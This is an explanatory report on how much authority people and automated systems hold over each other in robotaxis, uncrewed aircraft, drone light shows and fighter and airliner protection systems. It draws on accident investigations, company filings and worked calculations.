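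### What a robotaxi asks, and who decides

Robotaxi companies call this service remote assistance. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how theirs worked. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied that its staff could give information or advice but could not drive. Motional's reply describes a typical request:

1. The car meets something unusual, such as odd traffic controls at a pick-up area. It stops safely and sends the remote centre a description of the situation and a proposed plan.
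2. A member of staff approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes around the blockage.
3. The car checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it judges it safe.

The car starts the exchange, the person answers the question, and the car can reject the answer. The replies differ mainly in how much authority the person has.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Can they move the vehicle? |
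|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | No |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | No |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input in unusual situations | No |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or destination, and nudge the car a short distance | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
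| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Only with a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, which Waymo had never used outside training |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | No |

The car's veto is most reliable against dangers the car can detect itself. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. The veto is less reliable when the car asks for help because it does not understand the scene. A robot that needs a person's judgement to settle a question may have no independent way to detect a wrong answer. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

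### How many people answer the questions?

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control*, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. In its reply to Markey, the company said that about half of these assistants worked in the United States and half in the Philippines, and that they answered the average request in "a matter of seconds". The cars resolved the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answered.

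Neither Waymo nor the other six companies disclosed how often their cars request human help, but Waymo's other figures limit how much time people could spend helping. Seventy people on duty for all 168 hours of a week provide 11,760 hours of work. That is about 106 seconds for each of the week's 400,000 trips, even if nobody is ever idle. The true figure must be lower, since the 70 include specialists who deal with collisions and police. People therefore cannot be steering the cars for most of the trips, although they could be answering a short question on every one.

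Staff numbers are also a poor guide to response times without the number of requests. Markey's office concentrated on latency, the time a signal takes to travel. Waymo's median one-way latency was 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from those abroad. That difference of a tenth of a second is small compared with the minutes a car can wait for a free assistant.

### The San Francisco power cut

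On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but they sometimes send a person a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the power cut caused "a concentrated spike" in these requests. The backlog delayed answers and added to congestion, although the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

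Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a later filing to California's utilities regulator. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) adds incidents from emergency records.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo's cars begin to meet dark signals, without notable difficulty |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation where the power cut began and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
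| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual number, and answers slow down |
| 17:28 | City staff call Waymo's emergency hotline about a car blocking an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of stuck driverless cars than at any other time that day |

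Waymo had 829 cars operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 23:00. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, so fewer than 64 required someone to retrieve the car.

Waymo says the total includes stops caused by traffic and other drivers, so it does not measure how many cars were waiting for confirmation. Fire engines were blocked at 14:20, well before the surge in requests, so the queue cannot explain every incident. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, which could have disconnected some cars from their helpers. Waymo's account attributes the delays to the number of requests and does not mention lost connections.

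It also does not explain why the surge began five hours after the first signals went dark. The surge started around sunset, so poor light and evening traffic may have contributed.

### Why averages fail when cars ask together

In the earlier queue example, a shared positioning fault made the wait longer even though the average number of requests stayed the same. In San Francisco, the number of requests rose sharply. A company that staffs for an average day can be badly unprepared for such a surge, even with plenty of spare capacity.

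Suppose 800 cars each request help once every 100 minutes on average, which gives 8 requests a minute. If the requests are independent, the number will fall between 3 and 13 in about 95 per cent of minutes. With four times as many cars, the average is 32 and the range is about 21 to 43. The likely variation falls from about 70 per cent of the average to 35 per cent because cars that make more requests than usual are partly offset by cars that make fewer, so large fleets look easy to staff.

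If ten assistants handled the requests from the 800 cars and spent 30 seconds on each, they could answer 20 a minute. They would be busy 40 per cent of the time, and fewer than one car in 100 would have to wait for a free assistant.

Now a power cut makes every car ask once every 20 minutes. This is a shared cause, so a larger fleet does nothing to cancel it out. At first, 40 requests arrive each minute and the assistants answer 20. If a car stops until it gets an answer, waiting cars make no further requests, and the queue stops growing when

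0.05 × (800 − number waiting) = 20

This gives 400 waiting cars, half the fleet, and an average wait of 400/20 = 20 minutes. About 370 cars would be waiting after 55 minutes, roughly the time between the start of Waymo's surge and the suspension of its service.

These numbers are invented, but they show how a service that normally answers in seconds can fail within an hour. Covering the surge would take more than 20 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. Each request may also take longer during a shared emergency because of weak mobile signals or confusing scenes.

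Cars that block one another make the queue harder to clear. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. Telling the second car in a line to proceed does not help if the first is still waiting. The Whittle index would not solve this problem because it treats robots as independent.

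### What should a car do when nobody answers?

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension support his criticism. But the stoppages also depended on Waymo's choice to design its cars for management by consent, in which a car waits at a dark signal until someone answers its request.

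The theory of transfer-of-control strategies suggests that the cars should have taken back control, since delay was probably doing increasing harm as junctions filled with traffic. A car could have waited, say, 30 seconds and then crossed as it would at any other four-way stop.

The 7,000 successful crossings may overstate how safely the cars would cross without human confirmation. The cars asked for confirmation at only some signals, presumably those where they were least certain. Their success at other signals, or after a person had approved the crossing, does not show how well they would have handled the uncertain ones alone.

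Waymo has made two changes to handle surges of requests with a shared cause. A sudden rise in requests about dead traffic signals now triggers an internal alert, and the company can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. In the worked example, reducing requests from one per car every 20 minutes to one every 50 would bring the total to 16 a minute. The same ten assistants could then keep up, and cars would wait an average of about six seconds for a free assistant.

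Marking a region gives every car in it more independence at once. This saves staff from answering hundreds of similar questions, but a mistaken mark would affect hundreds of cars. To avoid overloading staff, Zoox says in its reply to Markey that it monitors how busy they are and can reduce the number of available robotaxis, activate more staff or transfer requests to another centre.

Waymo writes that it introduced the confirmation rule "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment". A precaution that causes a delay of a few seconds in a small fleet can block streets in a large one, so a company needs to retest such rules as its fleet grows.

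### The limits of company records

Waymo chose which figures to publish and when. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a regulatory conference on 9 January 2026, the company's representative cited trade secrets and declined to say how many cars had stalled. Three weeks later Waymo voluntarily disclosed the 1,593 stops, but still said that such data are generally confidential. The city still lacked the location and duration of each stop, which it would need to identify which stops affected ambulances or buses.

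SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday, but warns that city records are incomplete because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city recorded at least four involving driverless cars. Dispatchers also made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, one of which lasted 53 minutes. The call lengths measure how long city staff waited for Waymo, and the cars' own requests may have taken more or less time.

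Published trends can also mislead when they omit the total number of requests. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. The cars have probably become better at avoiding obstacles, but the share would also fall if other kinds of request had increased. Waymo says its cars make fewer requests per mile than they used to, but does not give the rate.

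Even complete records from road fleets would be of limited use for understanding military teams. Each robotaxi makes its own journey, and remote assistants mostly help it with the next few metres of road. When a military team loses a vehicle, its commander may have to reassign the whole team's tasks, using knowledge that a pool of interchangeable assistants would not have. A robotaxi can also usually stop while it waits for help, though it may block an ambulance, whereas a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying and burning fuel.

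The danger of correlated requests probably does carry over, because radio jamming can affect every vehicle in an area, just as a power cut can. An enemy who learned what triggers these requests could also provoke them during an attack.

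## Accident reports on unmanned aircraft and drone fleets

After an uncrewed aircraft crashes, investigators compare the recorded data with what the crew remember. The comparison can reveal which display or procedure let the crew misunderstand what the aircraft was doing.

### Nogales, 2006: one lever with two functions

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B, an uncrewed aircraft that can weigh up to 10,000 pounds, crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona, while on a border patrol. No one was injured. US Customs and Border Protection owned the aircraft, and the manufacturer's staff flew it under contract.

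The control room had two almost identical consoles. A pilot normally flew the aircraft from the first while a Border Patrol agent operated its camera from the second. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and explained in its *Safety Recommendation* (2007) that each console had a "condition lever" whose function depended on which console was controlling the aircraft.

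| Lever position | Effect on the flying console | Effect on the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the engine's fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

The camera operator's lever was usually in the middle position, so the engine would stop if control passed to that console before someone moved the lever forward. Under the emergency checklist, the pilot had to match the lever positions and make sure a pilot was in each seat.

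During the patrol, the data on the pilot's console froze. The pilot, who later said he was in a "hurry", switched to the second console without using the checklist. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) gives the recorded times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the second console |
| 03:32:58 | The lever is in the stop position |
| 03:33:01 | An engine-failure warning appears |
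| 03:33:15 | The camera picture disappears |
| 03:35:03 | The control room loses all data from the aircraft |
| About 03:50 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The pilot noticed that the aircraft was not holding its altitude, but he did not know why. On the first console, low engine readings turned red on the main display. The second console did not normally show engine readings on its main display, because a camera operator does not need them. The engine warning appeared on a lower screen among several other warnings, which were not ordered by priority.

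An alarm also sounded, but it used the same tone for every fault, and the technician thought it meant the satellite link had failed. The link probably was down, because the aircraft shut it off to save battery power after the engine stopped.

According to the technician, the pilot said the second console had frozen too. The crew then switched off the ground transmitter to trigger the lost-link procedure, a preset route that the aircraft flies by itself when it loses contact. The procedure required a climb to 15,000 feet, which was impossible without an engine.

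The second console was working, and the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. Switching off the transmitter would have made sense if both consoles had frozen, but it cut the link through which the crew could have reopened the fuel valve. It also transferred control to the aircraft, which could follow a route by itself but could not operate the valve. An instructor who arrived soon afterwards saw that the controls were in the wrong positions, but by then the aircraft had glided too low for radio contact.

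One proposed remedy would block a transfer of control while the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. This is a sensible hard limit, but it depends on an accurate lever reading from a console that may have frozen. The NTSB could not assess the change because the agency and the manufacturer had not released the design details.

### Wales, 2018: cutting the engine during a go-around

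The British Army's Watchkeeper is an uncrewed aircraft that can land automatically. On 13 June 2018, a Watchkeeper, WK050, touched down too far along the runway at Aberporth in Wales and veered to the right. According to BBC News' *MoD drone crashed into tree near Aberporth, report reveals*, which is based on the official report, the computer did not register the touchdown, so it aborted the landing near the end of the runway and the aircraft climbed away. The pilot cut the engine at 40 feet, and the aircraft glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond the landing point.

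The investigators concluded that pressing the engine cut caused the accident. If the crew had done nothing, the aircraft would have completed its go-around, and they could have commanded another approach.

This sequence does not establish why the pilot cut the engine. If the pilot thought the aircraft was still on the ground and about to leave the runway, this was mode confusion. But the pilot may have known it was climbing and no longer trusted it, with a school sports day less than a mile away. A clearer announcement of the abort would help with mode confusion, while distrust calls for training in what an automatic go-around can do.

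The Ministry of Defence (2019) released the investigation report with redactions to protect personal data, relations with allies and a contractor's commercial interests. The commercial redactions covered technical details of the contractor's system and processes, which designers of other aircraft might have found useful.

An earlier Watchkeeper had crashed after the opposite error. FlightGlobal reports that turbulence led the computer to register a touchdown while the aircraft was still flying. The aircraft pitched forward, as it would to slow down after landing, and dived into the ground. The system also indicated to the crew that the aircraft had landed, and they learned of the crash only from a call on the airport tower's radio frequency.

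Degani and Heymann's test compares the user's model with the machine's, so it could miss this fault. The computer had wrongly registered a landing, and the crew also believed that the aircraft had landed. Detecting the error would require an independent measurement, such as height above the runway.

Intervening in an automatic landing can also save an aircraft, as an incident in December 2020 shows. Both engines of a Tekever AR5 stopped as it prepared to land at Lydd airport in England, probably because of a data error on board. According to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), a pilot on the ground who could see the aircraft took control and landed it safely. A rule against intervening would have prevented the mistake at Aberporth in 2018, but it would also have prevented this rescue.

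### Melbourne, 2023: hundreds of drones in the harbour

On 14 July 2023, a pilot launched 500 drones for a light show over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne's Docklands. DroneXL (2025) reports that the ground computer began to display errors within 30 seconds. The pilot could also see that many drones were out of position. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Drone Swarm Goes Awry* explains that the drones still began moving to the show area automatically. The move was a form of management by exception, because it went ahead unless the pilot intervened.

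The wind reached more than twice the drones' published limit of 8 metres a second. The pilot put the drones into a hold, but the computer then lost contact with almost 400 of them, and most of these descended into the harbour. In all, 427 of the 500 drones ended up in the water, and divers recovered 236.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB, 2025) found that the ground computer had displayed the wind speed, but the pilot did not know this, and the software could not issue an alert when the wind passed the limit. The pilot therefore had a growing list of position errors without a warning about their common cause. A simple comparison of the measured wind with the published limit could have triggered a single alert that explained most of the errors.

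Once the drones began to drift, the pilot could do little for them individually. Even at one second per correction, 500 drones would take more than eight minutes. Only a command to the whole fleet could work fast enough, and a hold was a natural choice.

A drone can hover in wind only if it can fly at least as fast as the wind blows. If the wind blows at 16 metres a second and the drone can fly at only 12, it will drift backwards at 4 metres a second, or 240 metres in a minute, even though its software is correctly commanding it to hold position. The best chance to save the fleet was probably before the drones left the launch area, when the wind had already passed the limit.

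A better wind warning would not prevent every accident of this kind. In London in 2018, a small drone could not hold its position in winds beyond its limit. The AAIB found that the position warning and the drone's automatic attempt to return home triggered a software error. The software commanded a landing away from home, and the drone hit a tree. A better wind warning might have led the pilot to land earlier, but it would not have fixed the software error.

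### Orlando, 2024: a fleet without its launch file

Another show used 500 drones over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024. WDBO's *NTSB report reveals what led to Lake Eola drone show mishap* reports that five drones failed to accept their launch data five minutes before the show began. The operators rebooted the fleet. Fox News reports that they then removed two drones whose systems were not showing green, armed the rest and started the countdown.

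The first visible warning came at lift-off, when the layers of drones rose unevenly. Drones then began to collide as they changed position. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* and local news coverage describe how one drone struck a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, seriously injuring him.

The preliminary investigation found that nobody had sent the file with the final flight paths. The show was also rotated by seven degrees, and FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control* reports that this put the hard geofence, the boundary meant to contain the drones, too close to the crowd. iHeart's *NTSB Out With Report On Orlando Holiday Drone Crash* (2025) reports that the geofence margin had grown from one metre to five.

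A small rotation can move the edge of a large show a long way. For a drone 100 metres from the centre, the shift is

2 × 100 × sin(3.5°) = 12.2 metres

But if every drone had followed the same rotated plan, the distances between them would have stayed the same. The rotation therefore explains the danger to the crowd better than it explains the collisions. The missing file is a more likely cause of the collisions, although the early findings are not conclusive.

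Before launch, the operators could remove a faulty drone, delay the show or cancel it. The green status light probably did not depend on whether the final flight paths had arrived, so it gave them no reason to delay. Once the drones were colliding, the operators, like the Melbourne pilot, had too many drones to steer one by one.

The company proposed more preparation time, an on-call system to verify procedures and more training. Software that blocked take-off until every drone confirmed it had the right file would probably be more reliable, because it would still work when people were rushing to fix a late fault.

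### Separating mode confusion from other causes

In all these accidents, someone lacked important information, but that is not always mode confusion. The Melbourne pilot apparently knew that the drones were in a hold but not how strong the wind was. In Orlando, the fleet was in the right mode but had the wrong data. An indicator reading "HOLD" or "READY" would have been accurate in both cases but would not have prevented either accident.

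The Nogales accident is harder to classify. The pilot knew which console he had switched to, but he did not know that switching had stopped the engine, and he thought a working console had frozen. He was confused about the state of the system, but the confusion began with a skipped checklist and an unfamiliar lever.

Training contributed too. The pilot had 519 hours on the earlier Predator A, whose console had no condition lever to match, and only 27 on the Predator B. He had not completed five parts of his training, including airborne handovers. Customs and Border Protection had approved him to fly only with an instructor in the control room, but the instructor was in a nearby hangar.

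The NTSB named the skipped checklist and the absent instructor as the probable cause, and listed the repeated console failures, inadequate maintenance and weak oversight as contributing factors. But the first two recommendations in the NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) called for design changes to prevent accidental engine shutdowns and make critical warnings clear. Someone who read only the probable cause could conclude that better discipline was enough to prevent similar accidents.

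Some losses have mainly technical causes. Janes reports that investigators attributed one Watchkeeper crash in 2017 to ice in the airspeed sensor and believed that a flight-computer failure caused another. The former head of the UK's Defence Safety Authority also criticised the manufacturer and the ministry for not fully understanding the aircraft and for making it too complex for its crews. Better-informed crews might prevent some accidents that begin with technical faults.

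Low pilot experience is also easy to mistake for the cause of an accident. In March 2025, a smaller Tekever aircraft, the AR3, was destroyed during a training flight at Aberporth. According to the AAIB's *Tekever AR3* (2025), its pilot had 176 hours of flying experience but only two on that type. These figures alone do not show that a more experienced pilot would have saved the aircraft.

### Why a detailed crash report gives no accident rate

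The Nogales investigation established how one switch of consoles stopped an engine, but not how often such switches go wrong. A log recorded 16 console freezes in about four and a half months. If all 16 had led to a switch in flight and one switch had ended in a crash, the crash rate would be 6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 30 per cent. Even that wide range depends on a doubtful count of switches, because the console had frozen twice on the ground just before the final flight and the NTSB does not give the number of switches made in the air.

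Records of near misses would help identify hazards before an aircraft is lost. In July 2004, the engine of a similar aircraft flown by the US Coast Guard stopped after its operators switched positions and cut off the fuel. The crew restarted the engine, but the incident involved much the same hazard as the Nogales crash almost two years later. The NTSB later recommended that operators report all incidents and malfunctions affecting safety to the Federal Aviation Administration within 30 days.

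Counts of lost aircraft are also difficult to interpret. BBC News reported that five of the army's 54 Watchkeepers had been wrecked in mid Wales. Without the number of landings and automatic aborts, readers cannot calculate an accident rate for either.

Accident reports are even less informative about how often automation prevents harm, because a successful go-around rarely leads to an investigation. Suppose an automatic abort function saves 20 aircraft in 10,000 landings but contributes to one crash. The accident files will contain only the crash. To judge whether the function is worth having, investigators would need a record of every abort, including whether the aircraft could have landed safely without it.

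## Service record of protections that override pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force has used it on F-16s since 2014 and has counted the crashes it prevented.

The system is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024).

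### Why the software waits until the last moment

Earlier systems only warned the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that these systems were prone to false alarms and could not help an unconscious pilot. A disoriented pilot could also misread the warning or pull the wrong way.

Auto GCAS acts by itself. Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describes the main steps:

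1. The software scans a digital map of the terrain ahead. It keeps the highest point at each distance, which gives a simple profile of the ground.
2. It simulates the escape that the autopilot could fly: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull at five times the force of gravity (5 g) and a climb. The simulation allows for the aircraft's weight, load and thrust.
3. It compares the simulated path with the ground profile, allowing for errors in both.

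According to Edwards Air Force Base, the autopilot begins the real escape as soon as the simulated path touches the profile. The runtime-assurance filters described earlier use similar logic.

The trigger depends on the time left to escape, because no single height suits every dive. Suppose a jet flying at 250 metres a second can curve upwards at a net 4 g. The radius of the curve is 250² / (4 × 9.8), or about 1,590 metres, and levelling out from a dive at angle θ takes 1,590 × (1 − cos θ) metres of height. That is about 800 metres in a 60-degree dive and 210 in a 30-degree dive. A trigger set at 800 metres would act just in time in the steeper dive but nearly five seconds too early in the shallower one, where the jet loses 125 metres of height a second.

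### How designers limited unwanted activations

A pilot may fly fast and low on purpose, so a system that intervenes early would interfere with the mission. Lyons and colleagues give the three design rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots can switch the system off, and probably would if it kept interrupting them.

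The rule against harm can require the system to do nothing. According to the FAA VAIL Project, the system disables itself if it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, because it could otherwise pull the aircraft into the ground.

To find out how late the system should act, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at their own comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which helped researchers identify pull-ups that came earlier or later than the pilot intended. The "nuisance budget" is the time, for example 1.5 seconds, in which the system can act without annoying the pilot or letting the aircraft hit the ground. It starts when pilots no longer consider a recovery premature and ends at the last point when the aircraft can still clear the ground.

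Two arrows on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other as the system gets closer to acting. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The researchers also warn that pilots might use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would, but interviews with test pilots cannot establish how often ordinary pilots do this.

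An aircraft that manoeuvres more gently has to begin its escape sooner, which makes nuisance activations harder to avoid. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, note that certified autopilots generally pull less than 2 g. Their early tests in a light aircraft suggest that a choice of escape paths can partly compensate for this limit. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports that, in simulation, a control-barrier design avoided the ground in 99.88 per cent of cases without nuisance activations.

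### An override that takes deliberate effort

Pilots wanted final authority, so the first version on the F-16 test aircraft let them override the autopilot at any time. Testing changed the designers' minds. Skoog recalls, in a passage reproduced in NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, that a 0.3-second override could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. In the 60-degree dive above, the aircraft descends 65 metres, or about 210 feet, during a 0.3-second delay, even if the pilot does not steepen the dive.

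The designers therefore locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during a recovery, but still let the pilot pull up harder. To cancel the recovery, the pilot had to press a paddle switch at the base of the stick or push the stick with 19 pounds of force. A startled pilot is less likely to do either by accident. The version in service also has an override, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

Skoog told Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* that the system takes control from the pilot for one second or less in most cases. Fighter pilots accepted this and told him, "Take me out of the loop," because anyone so close to the ground had already lost track of the situation.

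### How many aircraft has it saved?

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably an earlier total. In the most recent dated Air Force count, from 2022, the service credited the technology with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-22 uses a different system, which may partly explain why the totals differ.

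Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* describes two cases from 2020. One pilot lost consciousness at 15,800 feet, and the system acted about 2,600 feet above the ground. The other passed out at 17,000 feet, and the system acted at about 4,000. Both woke during the pull-up and helped with it, but the Air Force Safety Center concluded that their own actions would have come too late.

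This is strong evidence for those two flights, because an unconscious pilot cannot pull out of a dive. The totals are less useful for judging the system overall, since they omit unwanted activations and any aircraft lost despite the protection. The developers' claim that it can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes is a design estimate based on past accidents.

The US Navy was slower to reach the same view of the technology. It acknowledges that automatic recovery could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025). A test squadron made 16 flights over desert and mountains to check for false activations in a version for older Hornets. Even if there were none, that would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that false activations occur on no more than 17 per cent of such flights.

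*Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) reports that this version is now ready for the older fleet. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will also begin installing Auto GCAS on its newer Super Hornets and Growlers.

### Hard limits at Airbus, softer ones at Boeing

Airliner envelope protection keeps an aircraft within limits of tilt, speed and load. On an Airbus with all its systems working, the pilot cannot override these limits. An A320, for example, will not bank beyond 67 degrees however far the pilot moves the stick. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel becomes heavier beyond about 35 degrees of bank, but a pilot who applies enough force can bank further.

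A hard limit lets a pilot in an emergency pull the stick all the way back without judging how close the aircraft is to stalling. The pilot can override a soft limit in a situation the designers failed to foresee, but can also go too far.

The A320's stall protection both helped and limited the captain of US Airways Flight 1549, who glided the aircraft onto the Hudson River in January 2009 after geese disabled both engines. All 155 people on board survived. The NTSB found that the protection let him pull the stick fully back without risking a stall, but that features of it also reduced the aircraft's response to his nose-up commands. As a result, the aircraft did not reach its maximum angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air).

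The aircraft hit the water descending at about 12.5 feet a second, compared with the 3.5 assumed when regulators approved the design for ditching. A slightly higher nose might have softened the impact, although the captain had also let the speed fall below his target, which reduced the available lift. The NTSB recommended that Airbus pilots learn about these features but did not call for a softer limit.

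### Qantas Flight 72: three sensors and a gap in the software

A protection can also act when the aircraft is in no danger. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air-data units began to send brief false readings, or spikes. Some showed an angle of attack of about 50 degrees, when the true value was about 2.

The flight computers compared the three units. If one reading differed too much from the others, the software ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. However, the ATSB found that the software could accept a second spike if it was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended. The computers then calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall and pushed the nose down.

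The captain pulled back on the stick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. It lost 650 feet before he recovered it, and dropped another 400 feet less than three minutes later. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, many of them by hitting the ceiling.

The crew had no simple way to cancel the protection, and the many fault messages did not clearly identify the faulty unit. Airbus first gave pilots a procedure for isolating a faulty unit, then rewrote the software to reject this pattern of spikes. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s, so the accident is evidence of a rare flaw in one hard limit, not that hard limits in general fail often.

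### The 737 MAX: one sensor and repeated action

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to make it handle more like earlier 737s at high angles of attack. The software worked only in manual flight with the flaps up. It read one of the two angle-of-attack sensors and lowered the nose by moving the horizontal tail. This movement can overpower a pilot who is pulling on the control column.

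On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor MCAS relied on read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS moved the tail at 0.27 degrees a second for up to 9.3 seconds at a time, or 2.5 degrees. The pilots could stop and reverse the movement with switches on the column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. They countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

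The day before, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft and stopped it by using two cut-out switches to disconnect the tail's electric motor. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also used these switches in March 2019, after a false reading set off MCAS. They then had to move the tail with a hand wheel, but at their speed the force of the air made this too difficult. They switched the motor back on, MCAS acted again, and all 157 people on board died.

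Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the automatic system from lowering the nose, but it did not stop MCAS. Pilots could override MCAS, but they had to identify an unfamiliar fault and use the switches before the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand.

The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and shuts down if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it cannot move the tail so far that pilots can no longer control the aircraft by pulling the column. US regulators allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020.

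### DJI replaces a block with a warning

DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, used to block its drones from entering restricted airspace by comparing their satellite position with a map (Fortune, 2015). On 13 January 2025, it changed US no-fly zones, including airports, power plants and the White House, to "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app alerts pilots but lets them decide whether to fly there (heise online, *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*).

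DJI (2025) says that the new zones use official data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and that the change fits the aims of Remote ID, the rule that drones must broadcast their identity and position. The change also makes it easier for authorised pilots to work in restricted areas, because a map cannot show whether a particular flight is authorised.

DroneDJ's *No more automatic No-Fly Zones* (2025) notes that operators are now solely responsible for violations. Newsshooter's *DJI Drone Update Eliminates Geofencing, Allowing to Fly in Restricted Zones Unlawfully* questions the timing, because a DJI drone and a firefighting aircraft had just collided near the Los Angeles wildfires. But the automatic block was still in use when they collided, so the collision is also evidence that the block did not stop every dangerous flight.

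Remote ID can help the authorities find an offender, whereas a block can prevent the offence. The block was probably most useful for careless pilots, who are also the most likely to ignore a warning. DJI had made a similar change in parts of Europe in 2024, and heise online reported that more EU countries would follow. A fair test would compare violations per flight before and after the change. But US enforcement of Remote ID began only in March 2024, so it would be hard to separate the two effects.

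### What separates the successes from the failures?

| Protection | Response to doubtful data | Length of action | How the pilot learns of it | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Disables itself | Usually a second or less | Arrows on the display, then a hard pull | Paddle switch or a firm push |
| A330 protection in 2008 | Rejected most spikes, but not all | Seconds, and could repeat | Sudden drop and many fault messages | No simple one |
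| Original MCAS | Did not compare the two sensors | Up to 9.3 seconds, and could repeat | Moving trim wheel, but no mention in the manuals | Cut-out switches, then a hand wheel |
| Redesigned MCAS | Shuts down if the sensors disagree | Once per event | Training and a sensor-disagreement alert | Pulling the column, or the cut-out switches |

These cases suggest that an acceptable veto needs to use independent sensing, have a narrow trigger, act briefly, make its intervention visible and include a usable override. The sample is small, and it includes the failures because they were serious enough to investigate, so it cannot show how much each condition matters.

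Protections do not always need independent sensors, since Auto GCAS added none to the F-16. Extra sensors help only if the software compares them correctly and stops acting when it cannot determine which sensor is right. The A330 had three air-data units and still acted on false data. In all three airliner accidents caused by false data, it would have been safer for the protection to do nothing.

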